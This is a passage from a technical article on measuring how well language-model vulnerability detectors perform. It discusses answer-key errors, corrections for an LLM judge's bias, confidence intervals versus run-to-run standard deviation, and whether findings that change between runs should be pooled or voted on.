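| Language model that reads the results from all three versions | 455 | 4 | 13 | 99% | 97% |

The second rule rejects valid attacks if the fixed version still fails for another reason. In one Linux case, an input triggered the intended flaw, but the fixed version crashed because of a related bug.

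The second rule also made the agents look almost equal. On V8, under manual review, Codex had 49 successes with GPT-5.5 and 36 with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code had 23 with Opus 4.6. Under the second rule, the counts were 18, 16 and 17.

The model grader's accuracy may not carry over to grading written explanations of flaws. It had crash reports to work from, and it made no mistakes on the two browser engines, where those reports gave the exact file and line. The reviewers also checked existing verdicts instead of grading from scratch, which could have made them more likely to agree.

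### Wrong labels in the answer key

An answer key with a label for every sample can still be unreliable. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) checked 70 random samples labelled vulnerable from each of four C and C++ datasets. They judged whether each function was relevant to the report, fix or tool warning behind its label, but did not test whether anyone could exploit it.

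| Dataset | Source of the labels | Correct labels | A trained detector's precision with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | synthetic examples | 100% | not applicable |
| Devign | developers' fixes, partly checked by hand | 80% | 71% |
| Big-Vul | fixes linked to public vulnerability records | 54% | 50% |
| D2A | static analyser warnings | 29% | 20% |

Between 20% and 71% of the "vulnerable" labels in three real-world datasets, Devign, Big-Vul and D2A, were wrong. Devign and Big-Vul label code as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but fixes often include tidying and unrelated edits, and some of the supposed fixes had nothing to do with security. For D2A, a program searched developers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "memory", but many of the changes it found did not fix a memory error.

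The last column comes from a detector that the researchers trained on each dataset and tested on the samples they had checked. All of these samples were originally labelled vulnerable, so precision had to be 100% before the corrections. After the corrections, precision was slightly lower than it would have been if every sample had been flagged. The detector had apparently learned to flag mislabelled functions about as readily as vulnerable ones. PDBERT's precision of 0.91 on Big-Vul likewise measures agreement with labels that are often wrong.

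Croft and colleagues did not check the "safe" labels because no method can reliably prove that code is safe. Datasets usually label a function safe because nobody has reported a flaw in it, and some of these functions contain undiscovered flaws. Their audit covers datasets published by March 2022, so its error rates don't apply to later ones such as PrimeVul.

Expert-written keys can be wrong too. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits blockchain programs, reviewed part of EVMbench's key and judged at least four of its high-severity flaws invalid. If that is right, a detector that correctly leaves them out loses recall.

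### Correcting for a judge's errors

Researchers sometimes use a language model as a judge to estimate how much code is vulnerable, for example among programs written by another model. The judge's flag rate is usually a biased estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed flaws. If the judge has recall R and specificity S, and π is the true share of vulnerable programs, then:

```
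flag rate = πR + (1 − π)(1 − S)

π = (flag rate + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)
```

Solving the first line for π gives the second. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

Suppose a judge flags 600 of 2,000 programs, or 30%, as vulnerable. To measure its errors, people label another 100 vulnerable and 100 safe programs, and the judge classifies 90 of the vulnerable ones and 80 of the safe ones correctly. The corrected share of vulnerable programs is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%, which means that more than half of the judge's flags were false.

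The interval has to reflect uncertainty in R and S as well as in the flag rate. With f for the flag rate, n for the number of programs judged, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of safe and vulnerable programs labelled by hand, the standard error is:

```
√( f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² S(1 − S)/m₀ + π² R(1 − R)/m₁ ) / (R + S − 1)
```

The standard error here is about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 24%. About 90% of the variance comes from measuring specificity on only 100 safe programs. Labelling more safe programs by hand would narrow the interval, but judging another 10,000 programs would barely change it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide which class needs more labels.

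The correction becomes unstable when R + S is close to 1, because its denominator is Youden's J (R + S − 1) and a small J magnifies any error in the flag rate. An error of 1 percentage point becomes 1.4 points when J is 0.70 and 11 points when J is 0.09, which is GPT-5.2's net score on the function pairs described earlier.

The correction can also fail if researchers measured R and S on different code. The share of vulnerable programs can change, but the judge's error rates on vulnerable programs and on safe ones must stay the same. Suppose two models each write vulnerable code 20% of the time. The judge has the error rates above on the first model's code, but its specificity is only 70% on the second's. It flags 34% of the first model's programs and 42% of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 20% and 31%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 11.

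In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found an even worse case in a test of general knowledge. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A biology comparison that used shared error rates gave a confident result in favour of the weaker model. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval.

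*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case to try the correction on. Seven models wrote Python programs that use cryptography, and GPT-4o judged them. GPT-4o flagged 56.0% of the programs by Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, the lowest share, and 89.1% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest. In a human audit of 210 programs, GPT-4o's judgments had 86.9% precision, 85.3% recall and 85.7% accuracy.

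The paper does not report specificity, but these rates are consistent with 93 true positives, 14 false positives, 16 false negatives and 86 true negatives, which would make specificity 86%. This is only an estimate, because the counts add up to 209, one short of the stated total, and do not match another agreement figure in the paper.

With these error rates, the correction changes 56.0% to 59% and 89.1% to an impossible 105%. The second result could be due to chance, because the audit was small, or the judge may have been better at spotting flaws in Claude's programs than in the audited ones. The judge flagged about half of the audited programs but three-quarters of all programs, so the audited ones were not typical. The paper describes the 210 audited programs as 9.33% of those judged, which is correct for one model's 2,250 programs but not for all 15,750, so the audit may have covered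 only one model's programs.

Manolov and colleagues argue that because the same judge assessed every model, its errors mainly affect the absolute rates, not the comparisons between models. That holds only if the judge is equally accurate on every model's code. They acknowledge that GPT-4o, the judge, could miss the same problems as the GPT models it judged.

### The false alarms behind a count of discoveries

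The main objection to counting discoveries is that it hides the false alarms reviewers had to dismiss. In the C and C++ projects of the project-scale study, CodeQL's sample contained 102 real findings and 627 false alarms, while Codex's contained 20 real findings and 2 false alarms. Counting only the real findings puts CodeQL far ahead. A claim that a detector found 100 flaws is therefore hard to interpret without the number of findings people reviewed.

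Reporting precision alongside the count solves this problem for the project in question. But precision varies with prevalence, so the figure may not hold for another project. In Semgrep's test, all 10 of Claude Code's IDOR findings in one application were real, but none of its 7 in another were. The agent may have analyzed the first application better, or that application may have had more flaws. Discovery counts are therefore most comparable when detectors scan the same version of the same projects and their findings get the same review. Measuring specificity still requires code known to be safe, as in the AWS benchmark.

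Counting discoveries also doesn't help a team that wants to know whether its code is safe, since a scan that finds nothing may have missed every flaw. Tests with known flaws give some idea of this risk. The best agent in SEC-bench Pro, Codex with GPT-5.5, triggered 201 of the 344 flaws, or 58%, when given 90 minutes for each. It missed the rest even though the prompt named the type of flaw and the source files to examine.

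## What a standard deviation of F1 over repeated runs measures

Papers often report a detector's score in a form like "F1 = 0.60 ± 0.02". The second number is usually a standard deviation over several runs, so it reflects only what changed between runs. Because every run used the same test set, a small standard deviation is not evidence that F1 would be similar on other code.

### What changes between runs

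A language model generates its answer token by token. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely one.

Answers can still change at temperature zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server usually processes several requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on the number of requests. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

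*Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (Berndt, Kessel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models changed their verdicts between runs on a related yes-or-no task. The models judged whether a software test was flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. At temperature zero, GPT-OSS-120b changed between 12% and 14% of its 3,813 verdicts from one run to another, even though the researchers ran it on their own machine. Qwen3-Coder changed only about 1% with the same prompt and machine. The researchers did not trace the cause.

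Some evaluators also put labelled examples in the prompt and choose them at random. Companies that offer a model over the internet may update it without notice. Whether a repeated run captures these sources of variation depends on how the evaluator sets it up:

| Source of variation | When repeated runs capture it |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | If each run generates new answers |
| Rounding and other server effects | Only for conditions on the server during the runs |
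| Random choice of prompt examples | Only if each run draws new examples |
| Silent model updates | Only if some runs come before an update and some after |
| Choice of samples for the test set | Never |

Five runs on one afternoon will therefore miss most updates. When researchers train a model themselves, the runs may also include randomness from training. In *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis*, Ni, Sabino and colleagues (2026) gave each of five runs a new random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. The standard deviation includes differences between training runs for the models they fine-tuned, but not for GPT-4.1, which they used over the internet.

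Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical answers from such a service. OpenAI's documentation warns that changes to its systems can still affect the output.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a detector runs five times on the same 200 vulnerable functions and its recall is 58%, 60%, 59%, 62% and 61%. The mean is 60%. The standard deviation over K runs is:

```
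SD = √( sum of (score − mean)² / (K − 1) )
   = √( (4 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 1) / 4 )
   ≈ 1.6 percentage points
```

The divisor is K − 1 because the mean is calculated from the same five scores, so dividing by K would tend to underestimate the spread slightly.

A standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would have if someone repeated the whole measurement many times. If only the runs are repeated, the standard error of the mean is SD / √K, here 0.7 points. More runs reduce this standard error but not the standard deviation, which they only allow us to estimate more precisely.

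A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would include the true value in 95% of repeated measurements. Here the true value is the average recall the detector would reach on these 200 functions over very many runs. For the mean of five runs, the interval is the mean ± 2.776 standard errors, or 58% to 62%. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval does not apply to recall on other functions.

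Five runs are also too few to measure the standard deviation well. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. In the example, that is 0.9 to 4.5 points. With three runs, the interval is 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured value. A paper that reports a standard deviation of 1 point for one detector and 2 points for another, each from five runs, gives little evidence that the first is steadier.

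The ± sign can stand for any of these quantities. A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) therefore asks authors to specify whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error and which sources of variation it includes.

### Splitting the error in recall

We can add the test set to the calculation by giving each vulnerable sample a detection probability q, the chance that the detector flags it in a single run. A sample with an obvious flaw may have a q of 1, and one that the detector never flags has a q of 0.

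An evaluator draws n vulnerable samples at random from a large body of code, runs the detector K times, and averages all the verdicts to get recall. The result can differ from the recall on the whole body of code for two reasons. First, the draw may include unusually easy or hard samples. The average q of n random samples has a variance of Var(q)/n. Second, the verdicts themselves involve chance. A verdict that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has a variance of q(1 − q), and averaging nK independent verdicts divides the mean of these variances by nK. The two parts add up:

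```
error variance = Var(q)/n + mean of q(1 − q) / (nK)
```

K appears only in the second part, so more runs cannot reduce the first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same split to decide how many times to repeat a question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise.

Suppose the detector in the example always finds 50% of the 200 functions, never finds 30%, and finds the other 20% half of the time. The average q is 0.6, Var(q) is 0.19, and the mean of q(1 − q) is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The standard deviation between single runs is √(0.05/200), or 1.6 points, which matches the five scores above. The next table gives the standard error of recall for two different purposes.

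| Runs | On these 200 functions | On new functions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 0.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.1 points |

With five runs on 200 functions, the standard error for new code is 3.2 points, more than four times the 0.7 points obtained by dividing the run-to-run deviation by √5. A single run on 400 functions would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points and require 400 verdicts instead of 1,000.

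The first column is the right one if only these functions matter, as when a team wants to know whether a prompt change helps the detector find a fixed list of known flaws. Most papers draw conclusions about vulnerability detection in general, which require the second column.

Treating the 1,000 verdicts as 1,000 independent samples gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 points, which is wrong for both purposes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of this mistake for models that write programs. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3. Intervals based on pooled verdicts were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same problems.

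On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. In the worked example, it could narrow the interval by 11%.

These limits depend on how many borderline samples a test set contains. In a case Miller considers, where q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, repetition could remove up to two-thirds of the variance, which would make the interval 42% narrower. Zhou and colleagues also note that their results apply to one temperature, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

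### A better estimate from the same runs

The standard deviation of a few total scores wastes information, because it ignores which samples changed. An evaluator who has kept every verdict can estimate the variation on each sample and average the results:

```
variance between runs = mean of [ K/(K − 1) × p(1 − p) ] / n
```

Here p is the share of the K runs in which the detector flagged a given sample. Wang compares the two methods using five runs on 100 questions that a model answers correctly half of the time. Both are right on average, but the estimate from total scores typically has an error about 22 times as large. In the recall example, a variance estimate from the verdicts on individual functions would usually be within about 5% of the true value, while one from the five totals would typically be off by about 70%.

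The formula assumes that chance affects each sample separately. It fails if one random choice, such as which examples to put in the prompt, affects every sample in a run.

### Lowering the temperature

Evaluators can reduce the run-to-run deviation by lowering the temperature, but this may not make the score more reliable. Suppose that at temperature zero the detector in the example always finds half of its 40 borderline functions and never finds the other half. Recall stays at 60% and every run gives the same result, so the standard deviation is zero. All the variation is now in Var(q), which is 0.24. The standard error for new code is 3.5 points regardless of the number of runs, compared with 3.2 for five runs before the change.

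Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, both for this reason and because doing so can change the average score. An evaluator should run the detector at the temperature people will use in practice.

### Bootstrap intervals for F1

Recall and specificity are averages of verdicts, so the formula above applies to both. F1 is a ratio whose denominator varies from one test set to another. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists F-scores among the measures that are not simple averages. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages but accepts it for more complicated measures.

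The usual method is the bootstrap, which treats the test set as a stand-in for the code it came from:

1. Draw samples at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original. Each draw can pick any sample, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all K verdicts for every sample drawn.
3. Calculate F1 in the same way as for the reported score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form the interval.

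Resampling the earlier test set of 1,000 functions, where a detector had an F1 of 59%, would give a standard error of about 3.5 points and an interval from 52% to 66%. Part of that error comes from variation in prevalence, because some resamples contain more than 100 vulnerable functions and others fewer. If the evaluator deliberately chose 100 vulnerable and 900 safe functions, it makes more sense to resample each class separately, which reduces the standard error to about 2.9 points.

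The standard deviation of F1 over repeated runs can greatly understate the uncertainty about F1 on new packages, as the results of Ni and colleagues show. They tested models on 189 JavaScript packages that an analysis tool had flagged, 137 of which were vulnerable. GPT-4.1 had a mean F1 of 0.858 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The paper's "95% confidence" bars extend 2.776 standard deviations either side of the mean. Because the paper doesn't divide by √5, the bars are 2.2 times too wide for the mean of the runs, but they are still far too narrow for F1 on new packages.

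The published rates imply about 131 true positives, 37 false positives and 6 false negatives per run. With those counts, the standard error of F1 across new samples of packages is about 0.021, seven times the standard deviation between runs. A program that flagged every package would have an F1 of 0.841 on this test set. GPT-4.1's F1 is 0.017 higher, but that difference has a standard error of about 0.014 even when both are scored on the same resampled packages, so the test does not establish that GPT-4.1 is better by this measure.

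This kind of error seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis in which Solomon Messing found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

### Keeping pairs and projects together

The bootstrap assumes that the units it draws are independent, but samples from one project are often related. In GPAC, for example, one coding convention caused thousands of false alarms. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole projects, with all their samples.

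*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of related samples on two public tests. The score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval, which ignores templates, had the same width in both cases and included the true score only 51% of the time in the second.

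The effect was smaller for real software. Qiu used results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python projects. The standard deviation was 7.1 points with 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two projects. How strongly vulnerability verdicts cluster by project will depend on the detector and the type of flaw.

Resampling whole projects works badly when there are only a few. In Qiu's tests, intervals meant to include the true score 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four and 53% with two. With only one project there is nothing to resample, and the intervals never included the true score. To correct this, Qiu estimates the differences between projects from other systems' published results and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. The widened intervals included the true score about 95% of the time.

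The bootstrap also needs to draw pairs whole, although this can make an interval narrower. GPT-5.2's net score of 0.092 on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.011 if the bootstrap draws whole pairs and 0.014 if it treats the two versions in each pair as unrelated.

Small test sets also make confidence intervals less reliable. In simulated evaluations with 100 samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary 95% intervals included the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The plain bootstrap also did poorly on small sets. Both methods give an interval of zero width if a model gets every sample right. For a simple proportion such as recall, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

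### Random examples in the prompt

In *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of labelled examples in the prompt improves detection. They ran two open models five times with different random seeds. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 90 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

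| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| Chosen at random | 0.491 ± 0.013 | 0.422 ± 0.373 | 0.345 ± 0.274 |
| Ones the model had got wrong | 0.500 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.667 ± 0.000 |

The first and third rows have no variation because the model cleared every function in the first and flagged every function in the third. The third row also has the highest F1, so a reader looking for a high score with a small deviation would choose a detector that flags everything.

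Even that detector's recall is uncertain, despite its zero deviation. It flagged all 45 vulnerable functions in every run, and the Wilson interval for that result is 92% to 100%.

With random examples, recall varied enormously while accuracy barely changed. Different examples made the model flag more or less code, both vulnerable and non-vulnerable, but did not help it tell the two apart. The paper's main text omits the standard deviations as "minimal". They are minimal in most settings, but the appendix, which lists them in full, identifies random examples as the most variable approach.

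Chance on individual functions cannot explain a standard deviation of 0.373. If the verdicts on the 45 vulnerable functions varied independently, the standard deviation of recall could not exceed 0.5/√45, or about 0.07. The examples must have shifted the verdicts on many functions at once.

The mean and standard deviation also describe such results poorly. The range within two standard deviations of the mean, 0.422, would be −0.32 to 1.17, but recall must lie between 0 and 1. With only five runs, listing all five scores would be clearer.

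### The same score from different verdicts

A total can stay steady across runs even when individual results change, because the changes can cancel out. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* tested six models on four WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites. Each plugin had one known flaw and was tested with five prompts, giving each model 20 cases per run. The paper repeated the test three times and counted a case as consistent if the model found the flaw in all three runs or in none.

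The table compares the standard deviation of the three detection rates with an estimate calculated from the individual cases using the formula given earlier. A case with mixed results contributes 1.5 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/3, and a consistent case contributes 0.

| Model | Flaws found in each run | Consistent cases | SD of the three rates | SD estimated from cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50%, 50%, 45% | 95% | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
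| Codex GPT-5.4 | 45%, 50%, 45% | 85% | 2.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55%, 70%, 65% | 75% | 7.6 points | 6.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50%, 35%, 60% | 75% | 12.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35%, 30%, 45% | 50% | 7.6 points | 9.1 points |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35%, 35%, 35% | 50% | 0 | 9.1 points |

Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in seven cases in each of the three runs, so its standard deviation is zero. Yet the paper puts its consistency at 50%, joint lowest with the other Qwen model. This is because Qwen 3.5 did not succeed on the same seven cases each time. Ten cases had mixed results, and these account for at least ten of its 21 successes, so it found the flaw in all three runs in at most three cases.

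The three totals were equal mostly by luck. If the estimate from the individual cases is about right, this would happen only about 3% of the time. Gemini has a larger standard deviation than Qwen 3.5, even though it gave the same result in 19 of the 20 cases.

None of these deviations reveals much about other plugins, because the 20 cases involve only four flaws. One was never found by any model, and some models found another with every prompt. A different set of four plugins could easily give very different rates.

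Even without luck, F1 can stay nearly constant on a large test set while individual verdicts change, because the changes average out. GPT-OSS had F1 scores of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.83 in three runs by Berndt and colleagues, although 12% to 14% of its verdicts changed between runs. If 13% of 3,813 verdicts differ between two runs and the changes are independent, the share of tests flagged should have a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points. A developer who asks about one test twice still has roughly a one-in-eight chance of getting different answers.

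A small standard deviation, if calculated from enough runs or from the individual verdicts, is good evidence that another run on the same test set under the same conditions would give a similar F1. It is weak evidence that the detector would give the same verdict again on a particular piece of code, and no evidence that its verdicts are correct.

### Is one run on a large test set enough?

Some evaluators prefer to use their whole budget on a single run over as many samples as possible. This is mostly right for estimating how one detector would do on new code, because each new sample reduces both the error from the choice of samples and the error from variation between runs, while another run reduces only the second.

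A single run is also enough to calculate the standard error. In the recall example, the usual formula for a proportion gives √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, which matches the one-run figure in the table. The evaluator does not need to know the detection probabilities, because the differences between samples in one run reflect both kinds of variation.

The argument is weaker when labelled samples are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate the number of runs that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget:

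```
best number of runs = √( mean of q(1 − q) / Var(q) × cost of a labelled sample / cost of a verdict )
```

If an expert's time makes a labelled function cost 100 times as much as a verdict, the best number of verdicts per function in the recall example is about five. A slightly different number does little harm, because the error changes slowly near the optimum.

Repeated runs are also more useful for comparing two detectors on the same samples. Hard samples tend to be hard for both, so much of the variation from the test set cancels out, while the variation between runs remains. Suppose two detectors have the detection probabilities in the recall example, so neither is better. The difference between their measured recalls would have a standard error of 2.2 points with one run each and 1.0 with five. If the evaluator ignored that both detectors were run on the same functions, the figures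 would be 4.9 and 4.5, and repetition would seem to help little.

Wang found that variation between runs usually exceeds variation from the test set in such comparisons, at least at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models was 11 points with one run and no pairing. Pairing the results reduced it to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from general tasks with answers marked right or wrong, so the balance between run and test-set variation may differ for vulnerability detection. Even with five runs and paired comparisons, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

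A larger test set does not reduce the variation caused by random choices that affect the whole run. If Hannan and colleagues had tested Qwen on 10,000 functions with one random set of examples, they would have measured recall with that set very precisely, but they would not have learned that another set could give a completely different result. Similarly, testing one version of a model on more functions does not show how the results would change with a later version, which matters because the provider may update the model.

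One run cannot show how often verdicts change. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a useful estimate of how far repetition could reduce the error, because every sample adds information. Measuring the effect of prompt examples takes more runs, since each run tests only one set of examples, no matter how many samples the run contains.

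## Whether findings that change between runs are a fault or a resource

Security teams disagree about detectors whose findings change between runs. Some treat the changes as a fault, because a reviewer who gets a different list each time cannot rely on any of them. Others treat them as a resource and pool the lists from several runs, because each run may find something new.

### The two views

In its 2025 test of coding agents, Semgrep scanned one application three times with the same prompt and got 3, 6 and then 11 distinct findings. This causes trouble, according to the developer website DZone, because teams that use static analysers normally assume a flaw is fixed once it disappears from the scan. With a language model, a finding can disappear by chance, and the team may close the report while the flaw is still in the code.

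Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) calls results that change between runs one of the most common complaints about scanning with a model alone. The company now lists consistency among the things it measures, along with precision, recall and the cost of each real finding, but its published results table has no consistency figures. Semgrep's product uses ordinary program analysis to list the places worth checking and asks the model about each one, so the model cannot skip a place at random.

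GitHub advises users of its scanning tool to run it several times on the same code, if possible with different models, because a second run can give entirely different results. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, argues that this variation can be an advantage when one run misses a flaw and another, starting elsewhere, finds it. It cites a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling each model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most models, but it also left more findings to check.

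People who favour pooling usually think a miss is worse than a false alarm. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* uses F2, which weights recall above precision, on the grounds that missed flaws stay in the code while false alarms do not make it less secure.

An early experiment illustrates both views. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model the same Linux kernel code 100 times. The code contained a flaw he already knew about. o3 found it in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66, and the experiment also produced 28 false reports. At that rate, a single run would miss the flaw about 92% of the time. Pooling all 100 runs finds it, but a reviewer must then reject 3.5 false reports for every correct one.

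### Snyk VulnBench JS

The most detailed test of repeatability is Snyk VulnBench JS, in which Tal and colleagues scanned ten small JavaScript projects five times with each of five Claude configurations. The answer key was again the findings of Snyk Code, their employer's static analyser. In the table, "matched" findings agree with a Snyk Code finding, figures after ± are standard deviations in percentage points, and the last word of each configuration's name is its effort setting.

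| Configuration | F1 | Matched, in all five runs | Unmatched, in one run only | Unmatched, in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 75.4% ± 0.2 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 75.2% ± 0.3 | 25 of 26 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 68.8% ± 2.2 | 26 of 35 | 17 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 67.4% ± 0.9 | 29 of 36 | 37 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 64.9% ± 3.5 | 29 of 36 | 25 of 54 | 5 of 54 |
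| All five | | 134 of 158 | 80 of 161 | 22 of 161 |

About 85% of the matched findings recurred in every run, while half of the unmatched ones appeared only once. The F1 deviations barely reflect this difference. For example, Sonnet 4.6 Medium's F1 varied by less than one point, yet 37 of its 60 unmatched findings did not recur.

These figures probably overstate the contrast. Tal and colleagues matched findings to the reference set by type of flaw alone, but they told unmatched findings apart by type, file and line. The same unmatched problem, reported a few lines lower in the next run, could therefore count as two one-off findings.

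One-off findings also make up a larger share of a combined list than of a single scan. Five runs produced 161 distinct unmatched findings, and 80 of them, about half, appeared in only one run. The 161 findings appeared 355 times in total, an average of 71 per run. One-off findings averaged 16 per run, or about 23% of those 71.

The most stable configurations also reported fewer findings. Opus 4.6 Medium found 68% of the reference findings and Sonnet 4.6 High found 81%, but 41% of Sonnet's reports were outside the reference set. Stable results can still miss vulnerabilities. On the largest project, Opus 4.6 High had an F1 of 40% in all five runs and missed every path traversal flaw in the reference set each time.

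### A circular answer key and two SQL injections

Snyk Code has a perfect F1 and a standard deviation of zero in this test because its own findings are the answer key and it always gives the same output for the same code. Tal and colleagues say that the key is circular if treated as the truth. A model loses points for reporting a real flaw that Snyk Code missed and gains points for repeating one of Snyk Code's mistakes.

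Two unmatched findings show how little recurrence says about whether a finding is real. One is the false SQL injection described earlier, where a dummy database only prints the command. The other is in a to-do list application, which deletes an item with this line:

```javascript
db.prepare("DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = " + id).all()
```

The line joins the item's identifier directly to the SQL command, and in this case the database does run the command. Tal and colleagues think the flaw is probably real and that Snyk Code should have reported it. The models reported both the false injection and the probable one in all 25 runs, so a reviewer could not have told them apart by repeating the runs. The two cases probably account for 10 of the 22 unmatched findings that recurred in every run, since all five configurations reported both.

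Findings that recurred were still more likely to match Snyk Code's. Of the 156 findings that appeared in all five runs, 134 (86%) matched, while at most 24 (23%) of the 104 that appeared once did. A team could therefore keep every finding and read the most frequent ones first. Wu and colleagues found a way to predict recurrence from a single scan. When several of their rules led to the same finding within one run, it appeared in all ten runs 73% of the time, compared with 16% for findings that rested on a single judgment.

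### HoF-Bench

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated runs add when the answer key consists of publicly confirmed flaws. It tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 CVEs from eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Each model received the names of the files to examine and reviewed every vulnerable version four times with a generated summary of the code's purpose and four times without one. A larger model judged the findings and credited only those that matched the CVE's code path, cause, attack condition and effect.

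On average, one run found 68% of the CVEs that the same model found across four runs. Four runs together found 12 to 20 more CVEs than one, depending on the model. Of the CVEs that a model found at least once, it missed 62% in at least one other run.

Mixing models helped slightly more than repeating one. Four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model, found 65 CVEs, while one run from each of the four leading models found 68 on average, though the researchers picked those four after seeing their results. Twelve runs split among three inexpensive models found 70 CVEs for $66, about half the $128 cost of the four Luna runs.

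HoF-Bench measures only recall. Every task contains a known flaw, and nobody checked whether the findings that matched no known flaw were real. Its closest measure of reviewers' workload is the number of distinct findings per rediscovered CVE after four runs, which was 3.4 without the summary and 4.1 with it. No human has checked the judge's decisions.

The researchers work for or with AISLE, which sells vulnerability detection based on language models, and AISLE's system discovered all 95 CVEs. The test therefore leaves out flaws that such systems have never found. Snyk and AISLE each measured the side of the question that favours their products. Snyk's results show that models are less consistent than a static analyser, and AISLE's show that a well-organized system can do a lot with cheap models. These commercial interests don't make either set of results wrong.

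### What pooling and voting do to the error rates

Suppose that a detector flags a given sample with detection probability q in each run and that the runs are independent. It fails to flag the sample in all k runs with probability (1 − q)^k. Pooling flags a sample if any run does, while majority voting flags it if more than half of the runs do:

```
pooling k runs          = 1 − (1 − q)^k
majority of five runs   = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵
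```

The formulas are the same for vulnerable and safe samples, so pooling also multiplies false alarms. For five runs they give:

| Chance of a flag in one run | At least one flag | Majority of flags | A flag every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 99% | 59% |

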